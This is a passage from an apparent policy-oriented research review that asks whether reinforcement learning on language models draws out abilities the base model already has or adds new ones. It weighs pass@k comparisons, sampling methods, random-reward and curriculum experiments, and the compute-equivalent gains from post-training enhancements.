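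Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward that ignores the reasoning could still improve it. Suppose a sound line of reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with a lower probability β. If a share *p* of the model's attempts are sound, the average advantage that GRPO assigns to a sound attempt is

(1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For an unsound attempt, it is −*p*(α − β)/σ. With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a sound attempt gets about +1.46 on average and an unsound one about −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But the result fits elicitation as well as it fits extension. If *p* is practically zero, there are no sound attempts to reinforce on that problem. The theorem also covers only the training problems and does not guarantee any improvement on others.

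Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about luck and read some of the solutions themselves. They took the hardest problems each model had solved, with success rates above zero but below 5 percent, and looked for at least one valid solution to each.

| Test | Base or starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

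On AIME, the researchers excluded a seventh problem that the base model had solved, because its solution skipped steps and they could not tell whether it was valid. The base models' rare correct answers usually came from valid reasoning, and the reasoning behind the trained models' correct answers was no sounder.

Their second reply comes from programming, where a solution that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The starting models caught up there too. However, Wen and colleagues point to another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported a lasting lead on a later edition of LiveCodeBench.

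The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The manual checks are strongest on grade-school problems, where Wen and colleagues do not claim that luck explains the result. On AIME, the checks covered six base-model problems, after a filter had removed 12 of the 30 questions as too easy to guess. Luck could therefore have inflated the full AIME curve even if those five solutions were valid. But the curves still crossed on the remaining 18 questions, so guessable problems can't be the whole explanation.

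Wen and colleagues' result depends on one pair of models and on the judge's standards. The judge's instructions list missing steps among the errors to look for. A base model tends to write briefly, so the judge may have rejected some valid solutions as incomplete. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand on difficult cases, which helps but does not establish that the judge is equally strict with short and long answers.

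The evidence still supports part of the original claim, that reasoning RL of this kind rarely produces correct answers that the base model could not also produce within a few hundred attempts. The stronger claim, that the base model could already produce every line of valid reasoning, has not been proven for the hardest problems. The objection also means that whoever drafts a rule must specify whether a correct answer is enough or the reasoning must be sound too. If the reasoning must be sound, the base model may be able to solve fewer problems than its pass@k score indicates.

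### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability towards good answers that the model already gives, sampling differently from the model should give some of the same benefit without changing its parameters. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete answer *y* with a probability proportional to *p*(*y*)^α, where *p*(*y*) is the base model's probability of writing it. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

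Low-temperature sampling differs from power sampling because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a first step A leads to one continuation with a total probability of 0.4, while B leads to three with 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours A. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of (3 × 0.2)² = 0.36, so it favours B. Power sampling therefore favours a step that leads to one likely solution over one that leads to several less likely solutions.

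Nobody can calculate these probabilities for all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program generates a block of text, picks a random position in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It keeps or rejects the new version by a formula that uses only the base model's probabilities. It tries ten rewrites this way before moving on to the next block. The procedure needs no training or answer checker, but for answers of typical length it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

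They compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
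| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics and outperformed it on programming. The results for Phi-3.5-mini deserve less weight because the model had already been instruction-tuned and GRPO was a weak baseline for it. GRPO barely improved its mathematics performance and made its programming performance worse.

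The low-temperature column may be the most useful one for a regulator. Lowering the sampling temperature alone recovered 67 percent of GRPO's gain on MATH500 for the first Qwen model and 54 percent for the second. A laboratory that measured its base model with poor sampling settings could therefore report a large gain from training, even though better settings would have produced much of that gain without it.

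Power sampling did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tried it on newer models. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning across three model pairs, probably in part because their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which left less to recover. On AIME, power sampling did not consistently help, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it did worse than ordinary sampling. The share of answers that ran out of space or otherwise ended without a result rose from 12 to 22 percent.

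So on moderately hard problems, resampling can replace much of the training, but not, so far, on hard ones. Although resampling failed on AIME, the base models may still have had the ability, since they caught up when they had 256 ordinary attempts. An elicitation method that works on one test may therefore miss abilities on another.

### Gains from random rewards

Researchers can also test what training adds by removing the information from the reward. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a model's answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

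A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain came from something already in the model or from the way it was tested. The effect depends on the model, which limits what looks like very strong evidence for elicitation. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. The first is that the training formula's limit on the size of each update can favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, which suits the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards combined with this limit mainly change how varied the model's output is. The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B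 could complete 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third is that strong models benefit more in general. The evidence offered for this is that the effect of the update limit is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the starting model and the prompt both matter. One experiment used strings of random tokens in place of training problems and assigned rewards at random. The outcome for an OLMo-2 model differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. An instruction can apparently bring out mathematical behaviour that random updates then strengthen.

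These experiments support elicitation for one popular family of models on one popular test. They do not rule out that models learn from correct rewards, and the results on clean problems suggest that they do. The experiments also weaken some of the other evidence. Wang and colleagues got their large gain from a single training problem with a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model on the same kind of test, so memorized problems may account for part of that gain. Karan and Du also relied mainly on Qwen2.5 and MATH500. The comparisons on AIME 2025, on programming and with LLaMA therefore matter more.

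### Larger models, other tasks and longer runs

Most of the models in this debate have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the high cost of reinforcement learning experiments. The models most relevant to an international agreement may behave differently, and later comparisons give some reason to expect exceptions.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) applied a statistical test to results on 1,060 new competition problems. In two pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the starting model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew. In two 7-billion-parameter pairs, the test found no reliable crossing. One of the trained 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork-OR1-7B, was level with its starting model at 128 attempts. The other, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead throughout, although its lead was statistically reliable only up to 33 attempts.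 A tie at 128 attempts still fits elicitation, though a lasting lead fits it less well.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clearer exception in a larger model. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3 percent of the problems and the starting model solved 85.7 percent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. By this measure, training extended what the model could do. But the training also began from a fine-tuned model and concerned a specialised task, so the result can't be attributed to model size.

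The type of task also seems to matter. Mathematics problems in these studies call for one long answer, while an agent acts in several steps and sees the result of each. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained with three algorithms stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports one category of tool-use tasks in which the trained agent was slightly worse than its base model on the first attempt (33.5 against 36.3 percent) but about 4 points better at 64 attempts, the reverse of the usual crossing. For recalling facts, however, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds the familiar pattern, with trained models clearly ahead up to 64 attempts and the gap narrowing towards 256.

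The order of training stages can also change the result. On GSM8K, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised first-attempt scores but lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the pre-training checkpoint raised both. Thirty-two attempts is a small number, and the base model might still have caught up with more. Even so, two laboratories using the same reinforcement learning algorithm could get opposite results from a test with a fixed number of attempts if only one of them did supervised fine-tuning first.

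Finally, the training runs were short. The 450-step GRPO run by Yue and colleagues sampled about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. When they sampled 32 answers per training problem instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They left open whether much more training would eventually make a model outperform its base.

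## Evidence that reinforcement learning can add skills

Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs. In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tried longer ones with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument for longer training, which is that base models catch up only in fields that pre-training covered well, and that elsewhere reinforcement learning can greatly expand what a model can solve.

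### Longer training with ProRL

ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, so any comparison is with a distilled model rather than a true base model. The training used GRPO with several additions meant to keep the model trying varied answers, including a change to the penalty on drift. Yue and colleagues had found that such a penalty left first-attempt scores about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. ProRL kept the penalty but periodically reset the reference copy from which it measured drift. If each reset uses a more recent version of the model, the formula given earlier implies that training can multiply the odds of a right answer again each time. Two rounds then have the same effect as one round with β halved, provided that sampling produces some right answers.

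Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested the trained model against its starting model. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. These are their counts for ProRL's second version:

| Questions | Both models solve | Only ProRL solves | Only the starting model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
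| Other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right on 96 percent of first attempts and the starting model on 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle that involves counting legs, ProRL scored 28 percent on first attempts and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

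Some of the 48 gains may be luck. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test of 8,192 attempts will include a success only 63 percent of the time. An unchanged model tested twice would therefore appear to gain that question in 23 percent of comparisons and lose it in another 23 percent. But luck is a poor explanation for gains across whole categories of puzzle. ProRL's first version stayed ahead on three categories, including colouring 20-point graphs, up to the largest number of attempts tested.

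The losses also matter less than the totals suggest, because a developer who keeps the starting model can run both models. Together they solve 48 questions that the starting model alone did not. These gains count as evidence that training extended capabilities, even when the losses are larger.

*The Invisible Leash* and a later study both suggest that the gains can be real but temporary. Wu and colleagues found that on AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model solved more problems partway through training than at the start, and fewer at the end. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through a standard training run. A noticeable share of those that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number dropped out, so the average hid the gain. When the researchers limited the updates to problems with no success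 in eight sampled attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (Failing eight times does not mean that a problem is out of reach. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time will fail eight times in a row in two cases out of three.)

More training steps alone do not seem to solve the problem. NVIDIA reports that ProRL's gains diminished after thousands of steps, and the model stopped improving or began to get worse.

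### Learning to combine known functions

ProRL's 48 questions are hard to interpret because nobody knows everything the starting model had learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task to avoid this difficulty. Each skill in their experiment is predicting what a particular function does to a string of letters. One function removes adjacent repeated letters, and another adds the string's mirror image to its end. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "tiheassaehit". They tested whether a model that knows two functions separately can learn, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the output of the other.

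The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions with meaningless names such as func_16, so it could not guess what they did. At first the model saw each function's code and worked out the result step by step. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it had to remember what each function did. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

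In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. It trained on nested pairs of functions, receiving a reward for the correct final string but no example solutions. The researchers had split the functions into two groups, one for this training and the other for the test.

| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
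| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included pairs also raised the score on four nested functions from 1 to about 15 percent. When both models got more attempts, the starting model caught up on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but on problems with five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points on the first attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts.

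Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kind of mistakes the model made. On three-function problems, the other versions mostly ignored the nesting or misread it. The model trained on pairs never ignored it, and most of its errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

The new ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic arithmetic, but had no reinforcement learning on the puzzle, solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of functions, it solved 35 percent of them, but only about 6 percent of four-number puzzles. A model that had learned to combine string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

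A sceptic can accept these figures and still deny that the model learned to compose. Llama must have seen a lot of nested code in pre-training. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 answers that each involved only one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, the second stage restored an ability from pre-training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) similarly says that in a large pre-trained model it is hard to separate new composition from the amplification of existing patterns.

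*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), a workshop poster, reports results that point the other way. The models in the study write short programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. Ma and Anand removed problems that had a shortcut. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, a single operation, so it does not test composition. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, produced no composition in models fine-tuned only on single operations. Adding 250 worked examples of genuine two-step programs to the fine-tuning raised the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts from 0 to 33.6 percent. Reinforcement learning then added about 2 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. Scores on three- and four-step problems stayed flat.

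Part of the disagreement probably comes from the models' different starting points. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so there were successes to reinforce. Ma and Anand's model had almost no successes before it saw worked examples. The tasks also differ. A nested string problem names the functions and gives their order, so the model only has to apply them, while Ma and Anand's models have to find the right operations themselves.

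Reinforcement learning can also help a model find a combination of skills, at least in simple cases. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and sorted their solutions by the shape of the expression. The models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used shapes absent from training. They learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) before lopsided ones, and they remained weak on those with a long chain on the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)).

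### Does combining known skills count as a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues count a new combination of known skills as a new skill. They cite research on how people acquire skills, which treats both the combined skill and the ability to combine as new. A practical argument also supports this view. Most difficult work consists of familiar steps in an unfamiliar arrangement. If new arrangements never counted as new skills, almost nothing would count as extending a model's capabilities, since every program is an arrangement of a few basic instructions that the model already knows.

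The case for answering no is that the training may have taught one general habit of continuing to the next function, while all the specific knowledge came from earlier stages. The Countdown result fits this view, because practice with strings helped only the model that already had the arithmetic skills. Ma and Anand likewise conclude that supervised fine-tuning determines how many steps a model can combine. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports a position in between. Using the same string functions, it found that reinforcement learning substantially improved composition at several depths after supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of combined functions.

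With a definition based on a budget of attempts, testers don't have to decide which skills are basic. The same training by Yuan and colleagues counts as elicitation on two-function problems that the starting model could solve within the budget, and as extension on five-function problems that it could not. The drawback is that the result depends on which problems the tester chooses.

### A model trained from scratch on rewrite rules

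Abdulsalam and colleagues removed the uncertainty about pre-training by pre-training a small model themselves, on an artificial language with 20 symbols and a fixed list of rules. For example, a rule might allow *b* to expand to *dff* and *dff* to contract to *b*. The pre-training texts were long chains of steps, each applying one rule in either direction. In post-training, the model had to shrink a string to one target symbol, and it earned a reward if its output had the right format and ended with that symbol.

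The researchers made problems harder by limiting the output to 256 tokens. At the first of five levels, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit. At each higher level, such a solution needs one more step. To solve problems at those higher levels, a model has to find shortcuts. Because the researchers knew every rule, a program could check whether each shortcut was valid. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, going straight from *bae* to *a* is valid, although it was never one of the rules.

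With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning on only the first three levels, the model solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. Early in training, it mostly got better at single rules. Shortcuts that merged several steps began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and were more common than single-rule steps by about training step 12,500.

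Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It too produced many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by the use GRPO makes of failed answers. Suppose that out of *G* answers to a problem, *n* succeed, and that some kind of step appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures. GRPO's push towards that step is then proportional to

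*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, reinforcement learning discourages it because it is less common in successes than in failures (0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25). Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model only on the successes, half of which contain the shortcut.

These results still depended on pre-training. When the pre-training chains contained few contractions in a row, the shortcuts never became common. A control model that saw more contractions overall, but not in long runs, did no better. The model needed some experience of working through a reduction, though it had never seen the shortcuts themselves.

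The main weakness of the experiment is that the difficulty comes from the output limit. The pre-trained model might solve some of the harder problems one rule at a time if it could write for longer. In that case, training would have made the model more concise without letting it solve anything new. However, the pre-trained model also failed 6 of the 16 problems for which a step-by-step solution fit within the limit.

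The objection has more force in the researchers' second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, had to simplify logic circuits whose gates had meaningless names. After some fine-tuning on single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the output limit but rarely solved larger ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four sets of 40 larger ones within 16 attempts. The output limit may have been the starting model's only real obstacle here. But the model did more than memorise abbreviations during training, since on 7 of 9 circuits it correctly applied a kind of shortcut that the training had neither demonstrated nor required.

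### Problems that the model never solves

As the DeepSeek-R1-Zero example showed, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group is wrong. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a correct one only about 1.6 percent of the time. Using problems of graded difficulty avoids this problem, because training on those the model sometimes solves can raise its success rate on slightly harder ones until they provide a signal too.

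Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training programme on this idea. They measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each practice problem and sorted the problems into five groups, from those it solved on the first attempt to those it failed to solve in 256 attempts. They then chose 10 problems that it barely solved and 10 just out of its reach, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. Next, they trained the model with GRPO on a range of groups that had enough solvable problems to provide a signal. They then measured the model again and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

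Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reasoning RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 test problems that the models had failed in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, about 38 that the models had solved before became unsolved. This ratio of gains to losses is far better than ProRL's.

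The teacher complicates these results because every round included a little distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend what a model can solve. The starting models and those trained with ordinary reasoning RL did not receive the teacher's solutions, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the grading from that of the teacher. A small amount of teaching may have been enough to make reinforcement learning work on problems where it would otherwise have failed, which is the explanation Cai and colleagues give.

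Some of the starting scores also look too low. A reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek solved 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, while the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 12. A tight output limit or a formatting problem could produce that result, and training that fixed such a problem would look as if it had extended the model's abilities. The problem counts also do not always match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86.

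### Rewards for partial progress

Another solution is to reward answers that are partly right. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, a model would almost never earn a reward for a complete solution, but it would earn one for the first step in one of every ten attempts. Once it could do that step reliably, it would start to earn rewards for the second. Researchers call rewards for partial progress dense and rewards only for complete success sparse.

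Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In one experiment, a model had to produce a particular film quotation, and the dense reward depended on how close its text came to it. In the other, a model had to solve a single AIME problem whose answer is 117. A larger model checked its reasoning for five milestones that the researchers had chosen for that problem, giving more credit for later ones. An answer of 118, which results from counting one solution twice, earned 0.6.

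| Task and starting condition | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, same model after training against the correct answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support in the base model", but their figures don't establish that. A model that solves the AIME problem on 3.9 percent of attempts is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts. The smaller Qwen model, which produced the quotation on 0.48 percent of attempts, had a 71 percent chance of producing it within 256. If 256 attempts are allowed, both successes count as elicitation. In the two cases where the success rate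 started at zero, it was still zero after training with the dense reward.

Despite the zeros in the last row of the table, the model that had learned to avoid the correct answer raised its average reward to about 0.6, the most that any answer other than 117 could earn. It had apparently recovered most of the reasoning and failed only at the final number.

The experiment shows that the form of the reward can determine whether reinforcement learning makes a rare ability reliable. The extra information came from the researchers, who knew the solution, its intermediate steps and its most likely mistake, and built all of these into the reward. A dense reward can therefore provide some of the guidance a teacher would, even when the model never sees a worked example. Such a reward would be much harder to write for problems that nobody has solved.

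### From small models to frontier systems

None of these studies tests the most advanced systems, and their largest models have 32 billion parameters. Frontier developers train for far longer, start from much stronger models, and often have the model use tools over many steps. Conclusions about frontier systems therefore depend on whether each of these differences favours elicitation or extension. Outsiders can repeat Yue and colleagues' test on a frontier system only if the developer releases the model from both before and after reinforcement learning.

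The evidence on longer training is mixed. The shortcuts in the rewrite experiment spread only after thousands of steps, so a run as short as Yue and colleagues' 450 steps could end before anything comparable happened. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for far more steps, although steps in different experiments are not equivalent. But ProRL stagnated, and its gains on some tests disappeared before training ended.

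A stronger starting model has more skills to combine but leaves less room for improvement on existing tests. Wu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 2,950 questions. It solved 16 that its starting model could not, and failed 23 that its starting model could solve. The starting model already solved about 85 percent of the questions with thousands of attempts. Such a result provides little evidence about harder tasks, which matter most at the frontier.

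Training is more likely to extend what a model can do on long tasks, because small improvements at each step compound. Suppose a task has 200 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete the task about once in 28,500 attempts, so it is very unlikely to succeed within a budget of 256 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99 percent, the model will complete the task in 13 percent of attempts. This is elicitation when measured by single steps, since the model could already do each one nearly every time, but extension when measured by the whole task. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the actual effect will be smaller, but it is consistent with the agent experiments described earlier, in which trained agents kept their lead over their base models as attempts increased.

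Results on short mathematics problems therefore don't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing new to frontier systems. How much it adds is still uncertain. A frontier model's total improvement isn't a measure of this, because developers may also have used mid-training and distillation.

### Where the two bodies of evidence agree

Both groups of studies fit a pattern that *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled setting. In that setting, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pre-training had covered the task poorly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pre-training often covers the kinds of problems in standard mathematics and programming tests well, which helps explain why Yue and colleagues saw the base models catch up. The string functions of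 Yuan and colleagues met both conditions.

In all of these studies, reinforcement learning also needed some successes to learn from, though not necessarily on the same problem. In the rewrite experiment, practice at the easier levels led to solutions at levels where the pre-trained model had failed every time. But training achieved nothing when a model had no successes on that kind of task, as in Ma and Anand's first trial and the film quotation with Qwen3-8B.

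Even the more optimistic studies find little evidence that a model develops a strategy unlike any it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained a model on each skill separately. The model often scored above 69 percent on each skill but had trouble with problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of practice problems that combine the skills. But on problems that needed a new kind of solution, the model's scores stayed near zero in most settings. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects and could combine what it had learned in new simulations, but its scores stayed near zero on kinds of motion that required a different approach. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on basic skills carried over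 only weakly to harder tasks that needed a skill missing from the training.

The two sides still disagree mostly about combinations of skills the base model already has. Both expect reinforcement learning mainly to improve reliability on abilities that the base model shows within a few hundred attempts. If the model lacks the components of an ability, both expect reinforcement learning to fail unless the missing information comes from elsewhere, such as a teacher or a detailed reward.

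## Whether an elicited ability is an advance for the rule's purpose

Whether making a model more reliable counts as advancing capabilities depends on what the rule is for, and more pass@k experiments will not settle the question.

### Finding the right attempt

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts writes about 255 wrong answers for every right one. Someone who cannot tell which answer is right gains nothing from the extra attempts, because an answer picked at random is no more likely to be right than the first. If an expert needs an hour to check each answer, finding a right one takes about 256 hours on average, or more than six working weeks. Most people would do without the model rather than spend that long. The rare success is useful only where answers can be checked quickly, as they can for a program with a full set of tests.

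Developers can sometimes build the missing check by training a verifier, a model that rates answers. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe a verifier that chose the best of 100 candidate answers on a mathematics benchmark. They estimate that this improved performance as much as increasing the original training compute more than 26-fold. Training the verifier took about 0.05 percent of the original compute, but answering each question then took about 200 times as much compute as before. With reasoning RL, the developer does most of the selecting during training, so users need one attempt per question instead of a hundred.

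Where users have no way to recognise a solution, training that makes the first attempt reliable gives them something they did not have before.

### Small errors over long tasks

Reliability matters even more on long tasks, such as the earlier 200-step task that a single mistake ruins. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, and the longest task the model completes at least half the time has about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that when accuracy per step is already high, small gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

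| Success per step | Longest task at 50% success | 200-step task, one attempt | 200-step task, within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 0.0035% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 68 steps | 13% | nearly 100% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 82% | nearly 100% |

If training raises the success rate per step from 95 to 99.5 percent, the model becomes about 10,000 times more likely to finish the 200-step task in one attempt. Such training counts as elicitation if ability is measured on single steps, but as extension if it is measured on the whole task. The whole task seems the better unit because it is what the user wants done. A laboratory that could choose its own unit could divide any task into steps small enough to make its training look like elicitation.

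Neither assumption behind the table holds for real models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that their accuracy does not stay constant over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Self-correction can make training that looked like extension look like elicitation instead. If the untrained model corrects half its errors, its effective success rate per step is 97.5 percent. It then finishes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts, but it has about an 80 percent chance of finishing at least once in 256 attempts.

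If accuracy falls over the course of a task, better performance on isolated steps would help less than the table suggests. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) argues that long tasks are hard because of the need to maintain coherent progress, not because of any individual step, since agents lose track of what they have done and what the task still requires. A program outside the model that records the work and audits each stage may also solve part of the problem. With a perfect check after every step and the chance to retry, even the untrained model would need only about 211 tries to get through all 200 steps. The case for counting elicitation as an advance is therefore strongest for long tasks in which mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

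### How large the gains are

Davidson and colleagues compare different kinds of improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same result. If a model trained with compute *C* and then enhanced performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*. They worked from other researchers' published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it outperformed GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

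| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

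Most of the surveyed enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain above 5. These figures are from 2023, for models that are now old. The gains also often applied to a narrow kind of task, whereas more pre-training tends to help across all tasks. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, found the data too limited to forecast future gains. It also criticised the compute-equivalent measure and its own reliance on an ill-defined "average task".

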